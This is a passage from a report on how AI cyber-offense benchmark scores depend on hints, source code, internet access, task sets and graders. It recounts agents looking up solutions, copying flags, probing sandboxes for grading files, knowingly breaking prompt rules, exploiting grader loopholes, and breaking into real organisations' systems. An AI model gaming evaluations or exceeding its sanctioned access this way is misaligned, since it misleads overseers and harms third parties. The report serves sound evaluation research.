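| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
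| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the websites, page addresses helped the models much more than flaw types did. The average across the six models rose from 10.4% to 19.3% with the page addresses, and only to 20.4% when the models were also given the flaw types. By the same rough division, GPT-5.5 found about half of the flaws it could exploit, Kimi-2.6 about a quarter and Claude Opus 4.7 about 70%, though the GPT-4 example shows how far off such estimates can be. Qwen and Kimi scored slightly lower with the extra hint about flaw types. This is probably noise, which suggests that other differences of a point or two don't mean much either.

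Another result also suggests that exploration is the bottleneck. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. The page addresses shorten the search, but they also show the agent how many flaws the benchmark counts and keep it from using its budget on others. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI-generation workflows, but the benchmark score didn't include it. Some of the improvement at Level 1 therefore comes from steering agents towards the flaws the benchmark counts.

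The network map didn't help on average, probably because 113 of the 156 machines were decoys and the map didn't show which ones were vulnerable. Details of the weaknesses raised the average from about 14% to 23%. The Claude Opus 4.7 figures are less reliable than the others because the model refused to continue in 12 runs, which Liu and colleagues excluded.

Hints can also be questions. In Cybench's guided mode, the agent works through steps such as naming the file that contains the flaw. The best model in this mode, o1-preview, completed 46.8% of the steps, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. This percentage isn't comparable with Cybench's unguided scores, which count whole tasks.

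### What source code changes

Giving an agent the source code changes the skill a test measures from probing a running site to reading its code, as in the gardening-club example. A white-box agent still has to confirm the flaw on the running site, because another check may block the attack or the faulty line may be unreachable for visitors.

Confirming a flaw can be hard even with the source code. CyberGym always provides the code and, at Level 1, a description of the flaw. Yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of the flaws whose known trigger was longer than 100 bytes, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark. Source code can also hinder agents, some of which printed files too large for their memory.

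None of these benchmarks measures how much source code adds. CyberGym and ExploitGym include it in every task, and Liu and colleagues never provide it. ExploitGym lets testers withhold the description, the proof of concept or the patch separately, but Wang and colleagues report no results with less information than usual. The closest evidence is the hint about vulnerable pages, because a web application's code normally shows which pages exist. However, the code also lists the safe pages and contains the faulty line, so the jump from 10.4% to 19.3% with the hint is only weak evidence of how much source code would add.

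Source code almost certainly helps more with some types of flaw than others. Some flaws can hardly be exploited without it. For example, some programs rebuild internal objects from data that a visitor sends, and an attack may depend on a private name that appears only in the code. Liu and colleagues excluded such cases to keep their test fair to black-box agents. This is reasonable, but it makes working without source code look like less of a handicap than it is.

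Source code should help least with weak passwords, which account for 6 of the 110 website flaws, because the code usually doesn't contain the password. Another 17 flaws let users see or do things they shouldn't be able to. Source may give only a modest advantage with these, because an outsider can often test for them with two accounts, while a reader of the code has to notice that a check is missing. For memory errors in C programs, source saves the agent from reverse engineering the compiled program, but an exploit also depends on how the program arranges its memory while it runs. These are guesses based on how the flaws work, and an experiment with and without source could easily overturn them.

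Agents can also use source code to look for flaws other than the one described to them, in which case the description does not narrow their search. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but only 120 through the described flaw, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but only 157 that way. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually come across a more useful one nearby. In a few runs, it decided that the described flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another, sometimes by reading the source.

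### Which setting is right

The case for black-box testing is that many real targets are private services, and an outsider has only their address. Liu and colleagues argue that website tests often start from a service already known to be vulnerable, and so barely measure an agent's ability to find hidden pages. Their results support this, since agents failed most often at finding the right page.

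Attackers and defenders of open-source software have its code, so withholding it from an agent would underestimate a real attacker. CyberGym's projects include OpenSSL and FFmpeg, and anyone attacking either would read the source. The same objection applies to some of the targets that Liu and colleagues chose, such as WordPress and phpBB. Liu and colleagues told agents to reach the target only through its web addresses, but a real attacker would have no reason to accept that limit. A model may also remember parts of WordPress from its training, so the test may be less black-box than it looks. The 36 flaws that the team added to the applications avoid this problem, because the public code doesn't contain them. Only some of the published XBOW scores come from systems that read the source.

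People also disagree about whether tests should give agents a description of the vulnerability. depthfirst wants the industry to stop relying on CyberGym Level 1, because security teams also need to find flaws that nobody has reported, and it recommends newer tests that cover discovery, proof and repair. On the other side, CyberGym's paper notes that public reports often lack a working proof of concept and that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from such a report. Wang and colleagues add that specifying the flaw in advance makes agents easier to compare and matches the work of defenders who must judge how serious a known flaw is.

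Whether to give an agent source code and a vulnerability description depends on which attacker the test is meant to imitate, but the choice also affects what the score shows about danger. A high score is more worrying if the agent had only the target's address. If the agent had plenty of help, a low score is more reassuring, because an attacker who lacks the code or the description may later get it from a leak or a patch. Testers with the resources should run the same agent on the same targets with and without the help, and publish both counts.

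## Internet access during the test

An internet connection can give an agent any of the help described so far, from source code to a working proof of concept, and sometimes the flag as well. Testers still have ordinary reasons to allow internet access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On hacking tasks, agents also read documentation and looked up numbers in FactorDB, an online database of the known prime factors of large numbers. Some cryptography challenges depend on these factors, and a human player would look them up there too.

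Internet access also makes a test more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access in its tests because a capable human attacker would have it, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains. An agent without a connection might fail because it lacks a tool that anyone could quickly download, and its solve count would then understate the danger.

Players post write-ups after a competition, so an agent with internet access can often find a step-by-step guide to the Cybench task it is working on. An attacker who targets a company's private website will rarely find such a guide. Open access therefore makes the task less realistic, even though it makes the agent's tools more realistic.

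### What a search tool added on old challenges

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave a web search tool to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking scaffold, and changed its prompt so that it began each task with a search. They tested it on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of competition challenges from 2017 to 2023, with up to three attempts per task. D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of the tasks without these changes and 24.07% with them.

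These percentages match 68 and 130 solves out of 540, the total that three models on 180 tasks would give. The web version therefore had 62 more solves. Lee and colleagues counted 71 cheating attempts in the web version's logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 and followed a published write-up in the other 8. Lookups could account for the whole gain, although the paper doesn't state how many of the 71 attempts ended in a solve. Because the prompt changed along with the tools, the experiment also doesn't show how much network access would help an agent that wasn't told to search.

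In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains every flag, and read the answer from it. In another, it found general guides to CTF techniques, then found and exploited the flaw on its own. Lee and colleagues regard the second kind of search as a normal part of the game, which seems right, since a ban on all searching would forbid something human players do routinely. A tester who allows searching therefore has to decide which pages are off limits.

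### Lookups and memory

A model may also know an answer because the write-up was in its training data. The solve count alone can't be used to distinguish this from a lookup during the test, but the two problems have different remedies. A lookup leaves a command in the transcript, and cutting the internet connection prevents it. As CAISI points out, lookups can affect even a challenge that appeared after the model's release. A model can recall a write-up from training without a connection, and this may leave no trace in the transcript.

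Lee and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory by telling the ordinary D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the assignment. Across two models, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign that a good part of the original score came from known solutions. The evidence is weak because a model can't reliably set aside what it learned in training, and the instruction to rely only on its own reasoning may have discouraged it from using general security knowledge.

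To address both problems, CTFusion enters agents in live competitions, where the challenges are new and no write-ups exist yet. If every agent had its own account, the scoreboard would fill up with AI teams, but if they all shared one account, each agent would see which challenges the others had solved. CTFusion therefore puts a program between the agents and the competition's server, so that the agents appear on the server as a single team but each sees only its own progress. The program forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself.

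In five live competitions in 2025, three models in two scaffolds solved 6.3% of the challenges on average. The same combinations solved 14.4% of the NYU tasks. The three models ranked in the same order in both settings. The gap is consistent with contamination, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions' difficulty ratings on the website CTFtime and found them broadly similar, though they call these ratings a coarse measure and their own analysis suggestive.

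Live testing makes results harder to check. A competition runs once, so the team couldn't repeat its runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error, and another team can't recreate the same conditions later. After the competition ends, players publish their solutions and the challenges become ordinary benchmark tasks.

### *Every Model Cheats*

The security company Dreadnode published a more detailed study of lookups in July 2026. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models from seven providers on the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, 13 of which are about cryptography. All the models used the same scaffold, which gave them a command line, Python, file access, and tools for searching the web and opening pages. The agent and the target ran in separate cloud sandboxes, and each attempt ended after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

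Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The first had no rule about shortcuts. The second told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to read the flag from the test's own files or search the internet for the flag or solution. The third warned that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the prohibited actions, and said that any of them would result in automatic failure, even with a correct flag.

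This produced 1,518 transcripts, and the team used a language model, a pattern search and human review to check each one for two kinds of shortcut. A web shortcut means searching for or opening a published solution; research into general techniques doesn't count. Infrastructure probing means looking through the agent's own sandbox for flags, settings or grading files. The results cover 1,495 transcripts because the team left out Grok 4.20's run under the second prompt, in which the model ended most tasks without doing anything.

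| | No rule | Short rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models counted | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Solves | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Clean solves | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Share of solves with a shortcut | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Share of attempts with a shortcut | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Attempts with a web shortcut | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts with infrastructure probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |

When no rule forbade shortcuts, 21 of the 22 models tried one at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no tasks in that condition. Kouremetis and colleagues call all of these shortcuts cheating, including those that no rule forbade. They follow CAISI's definition from its own audit. CAISI's *Background* to that audit defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model knew or should have known, so the label is little evidence of a model's honesty or dishonesty.

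Rules greatly reduced web shortcuts but didn't eliminate them. Under the strict rule, eight models still used a shortcut in at least one solve. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up, reasoned that it should not read it, and opened it about 80 messages later, after its own attempts had failed. The team found seven cases in which a model referred to the strict rule and then broke it.

As web shortcuts fell, infrastructure probing made up a larger share of the remaining shortcuts. Web shortcuts outnumbered probing by more than ten to one without a rule, but only by 25 to 20 under the strict rule. Seven models probed for the first time under the strict rule, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that prompts may redirect some shortcuts. The counts are too small to show this convincingly. Probing rose from 15 attempts to 29 and then fell to 20, and 12 of the 29 came from Google's two models,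 one of which had unusually long sessions. A safer reading is that the rules stopped most of the searching and had little effect on probing. Cutting the internet connection wouldn't stop probing either, because the files involved are in the agent's own sandbox.

### Did shortcuts inflate scores fivefold?

The paper claims that shortcuts inflated scores by up to five times. This figure comes from GPT-5.4, which solved ten tasks when given no rule, but only two of them without a shortcut. The ratio of ten to two measures inflation only if GPT-5.4 would have failed the other eight tasks without a shortcut.

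The study's method of classifying solves gives a reason to doubt that. It counts a solve as cheated if the transcript contains any sign of a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut produced the flag. The language model that judged the transcripts was instructed to treat the search query itself as the violation, even if the search returned nothing. So if an agent searches for a write-up, finds none and then breaks the cipher unaided, its solve still counts as cheated.

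The runs with a rule provide a check. The table shows all solves for the four models whose counts the paper describes as heavily inflated, with clean solves in brackets.

| Model | Claimed inflation | No rule | Short rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 times | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.5 times | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 times | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
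| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 times | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |

Under the short rule, which prohibited looking for solutions, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks cleanly. Its original score of ten was therefore close to what it could do without shortcuts. The four models together had 45 solves without a rule and 45 clean solves under the short rule.

Some of these changes could be chance, since each model attempted each task only once per prompt. To estimate the noise, Kouremetis and colleagues compared pairs of attempts by the same model on the same task under different prompts, where neither attempt involved a shortcut. In 18.9% of these pairs, one attempt succeeded and the other failed, equivalent to about four tasks in 23. They advise against treating a difference of four tasks or fewer between runs as an effect. GPT-5.4's clean solves rose by seven, which is unlikely to be chance, but the rise of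 four for Qwen 3.6 Plus could be noise.

The overall solve rate also changed little, averaging 41.5% without a rule and 42.2% under the short rule (204 solves by 21 models on 23 tasks each). For those same 21 models, total solves went from 205 to 204, while clean solves rose from 130 to 174. The short rule more than halved the number of web shortcuts, which should have lowered the total if lookups had supplied most of the cheated solves. Many agents seem to have searched for solutions to tasks they could have solved anyway.

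Lookups supplied some of the answers. Five tasks had no clean solves when there was no rule. Solves on those five fell from 40 to 15 under the strict rule, while the total for the other 18 tasks stayed at 170. On three of the five, the models produced 37 solves in total across all prompts, and only one was clean. But a lack of clean solves didn't always mean that a task was too hard. One of the five, a website challenge called frog-waf, had six solves without a rule, none of them clean, and six under the strict rule, five of them clean.

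Individual transcripts show how looking something up online can turn a failed attempt into a solve. On another website challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for more than 200 messages without getting past a filter, then found the missing trick in a write-up and used it to get the flag. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped trying to solve a reverse engineering task itself much sooner, downloaded the organisers' solutions, and found the flag written out in one of them.

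Comparing solves without a rule to solves under the strict rule gives a rough estimate of the average inflation. The 22 models had 210 solves without a rule and 185 under the strict rule, 174 of them clean. If the strict rule didn't otherwise affect how well the agents worked, shortcuts raised the count by 14% to 21%. The same comparison with the short rule, for 21 models, gives a range from almost zero to 18%. Both ranges are far below the 59% found by dividing 210 by 132. The strict rule may also have reduced some models' legitimate work, which would make the first range too high. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 20 clean solves under the short rule and 14 under the strict rule.

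These figures describe agents that had web tools and were told not to misuse them. The study had no condition without web tools, so it can't show how many tasks the agents would have solved offline. Some clean solves may have relied on permitted searches for documentation or techniques. Others may have come from solutions the model remembered, which a search of the transcript for shortcuts could easily miss.

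### Why audits of Cybench disagree

CAISI's audit of older Cybench runs produced a much lower figure than Dreadnode's. In their overview of the audit, Hamin and Edelman give 0.3% as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues report a third figure, 3.4%, from the Meerkat study, an audit of several agent benchmarks by Stein, Brown and colleagues. The three percentages measure different things.

| Audit | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
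|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.3% | Solves obtained with a flag or walkthrough found online | All runs, including failures |
| Meerkat study | 3.4% (16 of 464) | Solves obtained by finding a public write-up or overwriting tests | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | 37.1% (78 of 210) | Solves with any sign of a web shortcut or infrastructure probing | Successful runs |

Part of the gap comes from using different denominators. Dreadnode's 78 cheated solves are 37.1% of the successful runs but 15.4% of all 506 runs without a rule. The 15.4% is fairer to compare with CAISI's 0.3%, and it is still about fifty times as large.

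Different definitions probably explain much of the remaining difference. CAISI counted a run only if the agent solved the task using what it found. Four runs met this definition, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. They made up 0.3% of all runs, which implies a total of roughly 1,300. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted solves in which the agent only searched for a write-up. Their comparison with the rule conditions suggests that many of those searches did not change the outcome.

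The agents also had different tools. Dreadnode supplied a search engine and a page reader, while the agents in CAISI's logs reached the internet through their ordinary command line and Python tools. A tool labelled as web search gives an agent an obvious cue to search. The models differed as well. CAISI's logs included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but CAISI found successful lookups only by GPT-5 and o3, which were among the newest it had tested. Zhang and colleagues saw no leaked answers in the original Cybench runs of 2024, which fits this pattern. But Kouremetis and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's skill and how often it tried a shortcut. Both findings could be true if weaker models search as often but make less use of what they find.

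Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that rules in other evaluators' prompts may have kept the earlier figures low. Such rules can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI later acknowledged that its Cybench prompt had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs. They might help explain the Meerkat figure of 3.4%. Under Dreadnode's strict rule, 5.9% of solves involved a shortcut, which is much closer to the Meerkat figure, though the definitions still differ.

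None of the three percentages can be used as a general correction for other Cybench scores. Subtracting 37.1% from a published solve count would be wrong even for most of Dreadnode's own models. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which tools and rules the agents were given, and whether reviewers checked how each agent got its flag.

### Restricted connections

Testers can also give agents limited internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but its hacking tests let agents install packages and visit approved sites. This allows the most common legitimate uses of the internet, but agents can also get answers by installing packages. The agent that Lee and colleagues caught reading the NYU flags had obtained them this way. On the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found agents using a package manager to download a newer version of the program they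 were supposed to fix, which already contained the repair. Offering only the packages that the tasks need, in versions that the testers have checked, would be safer.

Another compromise is a search tool that filters out known solutions, like the one in DeepRed, the benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues. The filter is necessary because the team chose only challenges with public write-ups, which it needed for scoring. Team members read the transcripts and found that the filter had removed everything directly related to the challenges. They didn't run the agents without the search tool, so their results don't show how much a filtered search helps. The best model completed only 35% of the intermediate steps on average, which gives no sign that agents were following complete solutions.

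*OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests engineering work rather than security, has a design that could directly measure the effect of web access. Five models attempted 26 tasks eight times with web access and eight times without it, with identical budgets. The prompts differed only in a short section about web access. Agents with access searched a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026 rather than live pages. A hacking benchmark could copy this design and add a third condition, with known write-ups removed from the stored pages. That would separate the value of documentation from the value of published answers, and later teams could repeat the test with the same pages.

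All these arrangements depend on testers knowing what internet access the agents have, and several incidents in 2026 showed that they may not. OpenAI (2026) stated that its ExploitGym test environment gave models no direct internet access, yet its agents reached Hugging Face's real systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet without permission weeks before that breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents whose prompt said they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left their machines connected. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations.

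AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had declared the access condition accurately, but the agents used the connection in ways that the testers hadn't expected. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases matter more for solve counts, because an agent that can reach a stranger's server can probably also reach a write-up of the challenge, even in a test that its designers describe as offline.

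## Which tasks are counted and what the grader accepts

Two teams can give their agents identical access and still report different solve rates. One team may have left out tasks that the other counted, or used a grader that accepted attacks the other team's grader would have rejected. Readers can't detect either difference from the benchmark's name.

### Different task sets under one name

Dhakal and colleagues ran all 104 tasks in the XBOW benchmark. They note that the published score of Red-MIRROR, a specialised hacking scaffold, covers a selected subset of 50 tasks and is not directly comparable with results on the full set. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used 30 of the tasks, chosen to cover 14 types of flaw at three levels of difficulty. They first solved each one by hand so that they could see where agents went wrong.

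Other benchmarks vary in the same way.

| Benchmark | Tasks counted | Who counted them | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 104 | Dhakal and colleagues | All, after repairs to about 40 |
| XBOW | 50 | Red-MIRROR | A selected subset |
| XBOW | 30 | Bouchari and colleagues | Hand-picked for variety |
| Cybench | 40 | CAISI | All |
| Cybench | 35 | Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview | A subset |
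| Cybench | 33 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Those that passed an automated check |
| Cybench | 23 | Kouremetis and colleagues | Those of medium difficulty |
| CVE-Bench | 34 of 40 | OpenAI, for GPT-5.3-Codex | A subset |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | CAISI | Some public tasks and some private ones |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 of 200 | *CyberEvolver* | Those that started reliably |

Bouchari and colleagues found that their best systems solved 19 of the 30 XBOW tasks (63%), well short of the near-human results claimed in earlier work. The choice of tasks may explain part of this gap. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another visitor's browser, is the main flaw in 3 of their 30 tasks, but 23 of the full set of 104 involve it. When Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 72% of its attempts on those 23 tasks succeeded, compared with 67% overall.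 But the two teams also used different scaffolds and limits, so their results don't show how much the choice of tasks mattered.

Small subsets are especially unreliable for claims about particular skills. Bouchari and colleagues report that agents struggled with business logic flaws, where a site's own rules allow something they shouldn't, such as a negative price. Their subset has three such tasks, while the full benchmark has seven. GPT-5 in Codex succeeded in 79% of its attempts on those seven, above its average.

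Task selection can also change which agent ranks first. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing flaws in 250 tasks, covering 185 types of weakness. The leaders were within three percentage points of each other on a single attempt, and the top agent varied by programming language and class of weakness. The best agent solved 198 tasks in up to four attempts, while the top three together solved 226, so they did not all solve the same tasks.

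### How leaving out tasks raises a percentage

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent solves 60. Ten of the tasks can't be solved because their targets don't start. Another 20 are very hard, and the agent solves two of them.

| Tasks counted | Solved | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| The 90 that work | 60 | 66.7% |
| The 70 that work and aren't very hard | 58 | 82.9% |

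The agent is the same in every row. Leaving out a group of tasks that it solves less often than average raises its percentage, and leaving out easy tasks lowers it.

Dropping the broken tasks is reasonable because failing them doesn't reflect the agent's skill. The 82.9% is an accurate score for the 70 easier tasks, but readers could mistake it for a score on the whole benchmark.

A broken task and a very hard one can look the same, because no agent solves either. The best way to distinguish them is to run a known solution. XBOW's developers don't release official solutions, so a team has to work them out, as Bouchari and colleagues did for their 30 tasks. An advantage of their small set is that they know every task in it is solvable.

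Even justified exclusions can affect some task categories far more than others. *CyberEvolver*, which tests a system that rewrites its own scaffold after failed attempts, excluded eight NYU tasks because seven failed to start and one lacked a required file. The system's 54.7% with the model Kimi-K2.5 corresponds to 105 solves out of 192, which would be 52.5% of the original 200. The overall difference is small, but five of the eight excluded tasks were about websites. The paper's table of the remaining tasks lists 19 website tasks, but its categories add up to 200, so it appears to describe the original benchmark. If so, the exclusions removed about a quarter of the website tasks.

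When a paper reports results for only some of a benchmark's tasks, readers can still work out the range of possible scores on the full set. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. The model's score on all 40 would be 76.5% if it failed the other six and 91.5% if it solved them.

### Repairs and versions

Repairing a broken target keeps the task in the count. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of XBOW's 104 targets before they could run the full set. If none of those targets worked beforehand, an agent could have solved at most about 64 tasks, or 62%, without the repairs. GPT-5 in Codex solved 70 in each pass, so the unrepaired benchmark could have understated its ability.

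A repair can also change a task's difficulty. For example, a newer version of a component might lack the intended flaw or add an easier one. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that their copy now differs from the ones other papers used. They published their repairs, so another team can at least test on the same targets.

Some targets start correctly but break during the test. In one NYU task, repeated connections left processes running until the container ran out of memory, so an agent could fail because it connected many times. *CyberEvolver* fixed this by making the target clean up after each connection.

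Official updates to a benchmark can change its tasks too. Several CVE-Bench tasks used the same version of LoLLMS, a program for running language models, which contained more than one of the vulnerabilities the benchmark tests. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, the benchmark's developers, explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they restricted these targets so that an agent could no longer solve all of these tasks at once. A solve count from the original version may therefore include tasks that were easier than their current versions.

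### How CVE-Bench accepted the wrong attacks

CVE-Bench's grader checks only for an effect on the target, such as a new file or a server that stops responding, so an agent can succeed without using the flaw that the task is about. CAISI found this on several of the 15 tasks in its own version of the benchmark. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding.

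GPT-4o did disable the server, and a real attacker might be content with that. But flooding a server with data requires much less skill than finding and exploiting the intended flaw, and it might have worked just as well if the flaw had been fixed. Other models, including Claude Opus 4, o1, o3 and o4-mini, also got around the intended flaw. Several found loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the problem was in those tasks and not in one model's unusual behaviour.

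Some agents passed tasks in the public version of CVE-Bench without causing the intended effect. In one type of attack, the attacker extracts information from a database by sending a command that makes it pause if a guess is correct, then timing the response. The original grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the log showed the whole request, including parts the database never carried out, so an agent could pass by putting the command where it had no effect. The revised grader requires the agent to extract specific data. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that this change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

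In another type of attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly, since both were on the same Docker network. The developers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task. They changed the server to accept connections only from the website, which affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. They also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one that had let agents open the administrator's page without a password.

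*CyberEvolver* used version 2.1.0 and found a fault that the revisions hadn't removed. On tasks involving the website software WordPress, the grader could record the target's starting state before WordPress had finished setting up its database. It could then mistake the setup changes for a successful attack and credit an agent that had done nothing. *CyberEvolver* fixed this by waiting until WordPress had finished.

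A grader can also reject attacks that worked. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that the grader sometimes crashed and the harness recorded the crash as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a company that was testing an agent on the benchmark, and the agent's claim to have found a serious flaw doesn't prove that it exploited one. But a crash gives no information about whether the attack worked, so a harness should record it separately and repeat the check.

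### What the 33% measures

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) introduces a checklist for benchmark designers and uses CVE-Bench as a case study. The abstract states that the checklist "reduces the performance overestimation by 33%", and the introduction specifies that this is "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points. The case study gives the figure as 32.5% and attributes it to the faulty check for the pause command. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the same figure as "up to 32.5%", so it appears to be the largest fall they observed from correcting that check, not the average error in CVE-Bench scores.

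The best of the first published CVE-Bench results was 12.5%, so the 33-point figure can't be a correction to them. *CyberEvolver* reports that the best agent's score, counting tasks solved at least once in five attempts, fell from about 57.5% to about 12.5% after the correction. The corrected score matches the best result in the original paper, so this loophole may not have inflated the original results at all.

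The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. A fall from 57.5% to 12.5% is 45 points, not 32.5. On 40 tasks, 32.5 points would be 13 tasks, but the correction affected only nine. The 10% fall from the other correction would be four tasks, but that correction affected only three. The percentages may have a different base, which neither account explains. There is good evidence that the loopholes produced false solves, but the 33% figure is too uncertain to use for adjusting other scores.

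### What a random flag proves

Using a new random flag for each run stops a model from submitting one it remembers from training and makes a correct guess almost impossible. CAISI found that every model it checked tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, often by combining words from the task description. None of the guesses worked, even though Cybench's flags are fixed.

A model can still reproduce an attack from its training data. In the gardening-club example, a model whose training data included a write-up could repeat the search described there and get the new flag. This would not show that it could find the flaw or work out the attack on its own.

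Models can remember patches as well as attacks. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes tests of several coding agents by the security company Endor Labs. The first results looked strong, but a closer review found that some scores were inflated, partly because models had recalled the software maintainers' published patches. A random flag would not prevent this, because the remembered answer is code rather than a secret string.

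Dhakal and colleagues suggest testing agents on unpublished targets, or on altered versions of public ones that keep the same flaw. For example, the gardening club's flaw could move from the search box to a plant-swap form. An agent that can detect this kind of flaw should still find it, while one that only repeats a memorized write-up would try the wrong page. Running the same agent on both versions would give an estimate of how much memorization contributed to its score.

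Solutions are hard to keep private once researchers publish their results. Bouchari and colleagues follow the policy of XBOW's developers and share their handmade solutions only on request. However, they have published their agents' transcripts, and a transcript of a successful attack contains a solution. The transcripts let others check the results, but future models may learn from them.

### Full solves and partial credit

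An ordinary solve count gives no credit for partial progress toward a flag. In preliminary tests of DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent obtained a final flag, so every agent would have scored zero. The team instead used public write-ups to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining access to the machine. The ten models they then tested completed between 5% and 35% of the checkpoints on average.

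The best model's 35% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of challenges the model solved. An agent that completes four of the ten checkpoints in each of ten challenges scores 40%, and so does an agent that solves four of the challenges and completes no checkpoints in the other six. Their solve counts are zero and four, and the second agent is clearly more dangerous to those four targets.

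Partial credit also depends on how the challenge is divided into checkpoints. DeepRed gives every checkpoint equal weight, so identifying a service can count as much as taking over the machine. Because the checkpoints are based on the write-up, an agent that takes a different route may miss some of them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no such cases in the runs they checked by hand.

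Grading also requires deciding which checkpoints an agent reached, which is harder than comparing two strings. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each transcript and another judge the summary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, human raters averaged 0.78 with each other, and the best pair of models averaged 0.72 with the humans. When a different model wrote the summaries for the same judge, agreement fell to −0.26, below chance. A poor summary can therefore make the score unreliable even if the judge is good.

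In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used eleven milestones on 120 deliberately vulnerable targets from Vulhub, a public collection. The milestones require results, such as confirming a flaw, running a command on the target or gaining full control of it. The researchers rejected milestones that only recorded an activity, such as searching a website for hidden pages, because an agent can do this without learning anything useful.

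They also reported the share of targets on which each system reached each milestone, which is more informative than a single average. Their own system, CheckMate, gained an interactive command line on the target in 88% of its attempts. Apart from Claude Code, the earlier systems rarely got further than obtaining or writing an exploit. PentestGPT's results fell sharply after the first milestone, which is finding the target's open ports and services. PentestAgent never got past obtaining an exploit.

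The last four milestones include gaining administrator rights and moving to another machine. Many Vulhub targets simulate a flaw in a single application and may offer no way to do either, so a low percentage on these milestones may reflect the targets rather than the agent's skill. To measure skill, the percentage should include only targets where someone has confirmed that the milestone is possible.

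## Model, scaffold, attempts and budget

Two tests with the same access, tasks and accepted attacks can still produce different solve counts. The agents may run on different models or scaffolds, or one test may allow more attempts or a larger budget. The same agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models generate text partly at random.

Dhakal and colleagues measured several of these influences on the XBOW benchmark. They tested seven combinations of scaffold, prompt and model, and ran each twice on all 104 tasks, with the same isolation and the same repaired targets. Their results are therefore easier to interpret than comparisons between papers, where many things change at once.

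### One model in three scaffolds

The team started with three ordinary coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. All three used GPT-5 and could spend up to $0.75 per task.

| Scaffold | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either pass | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
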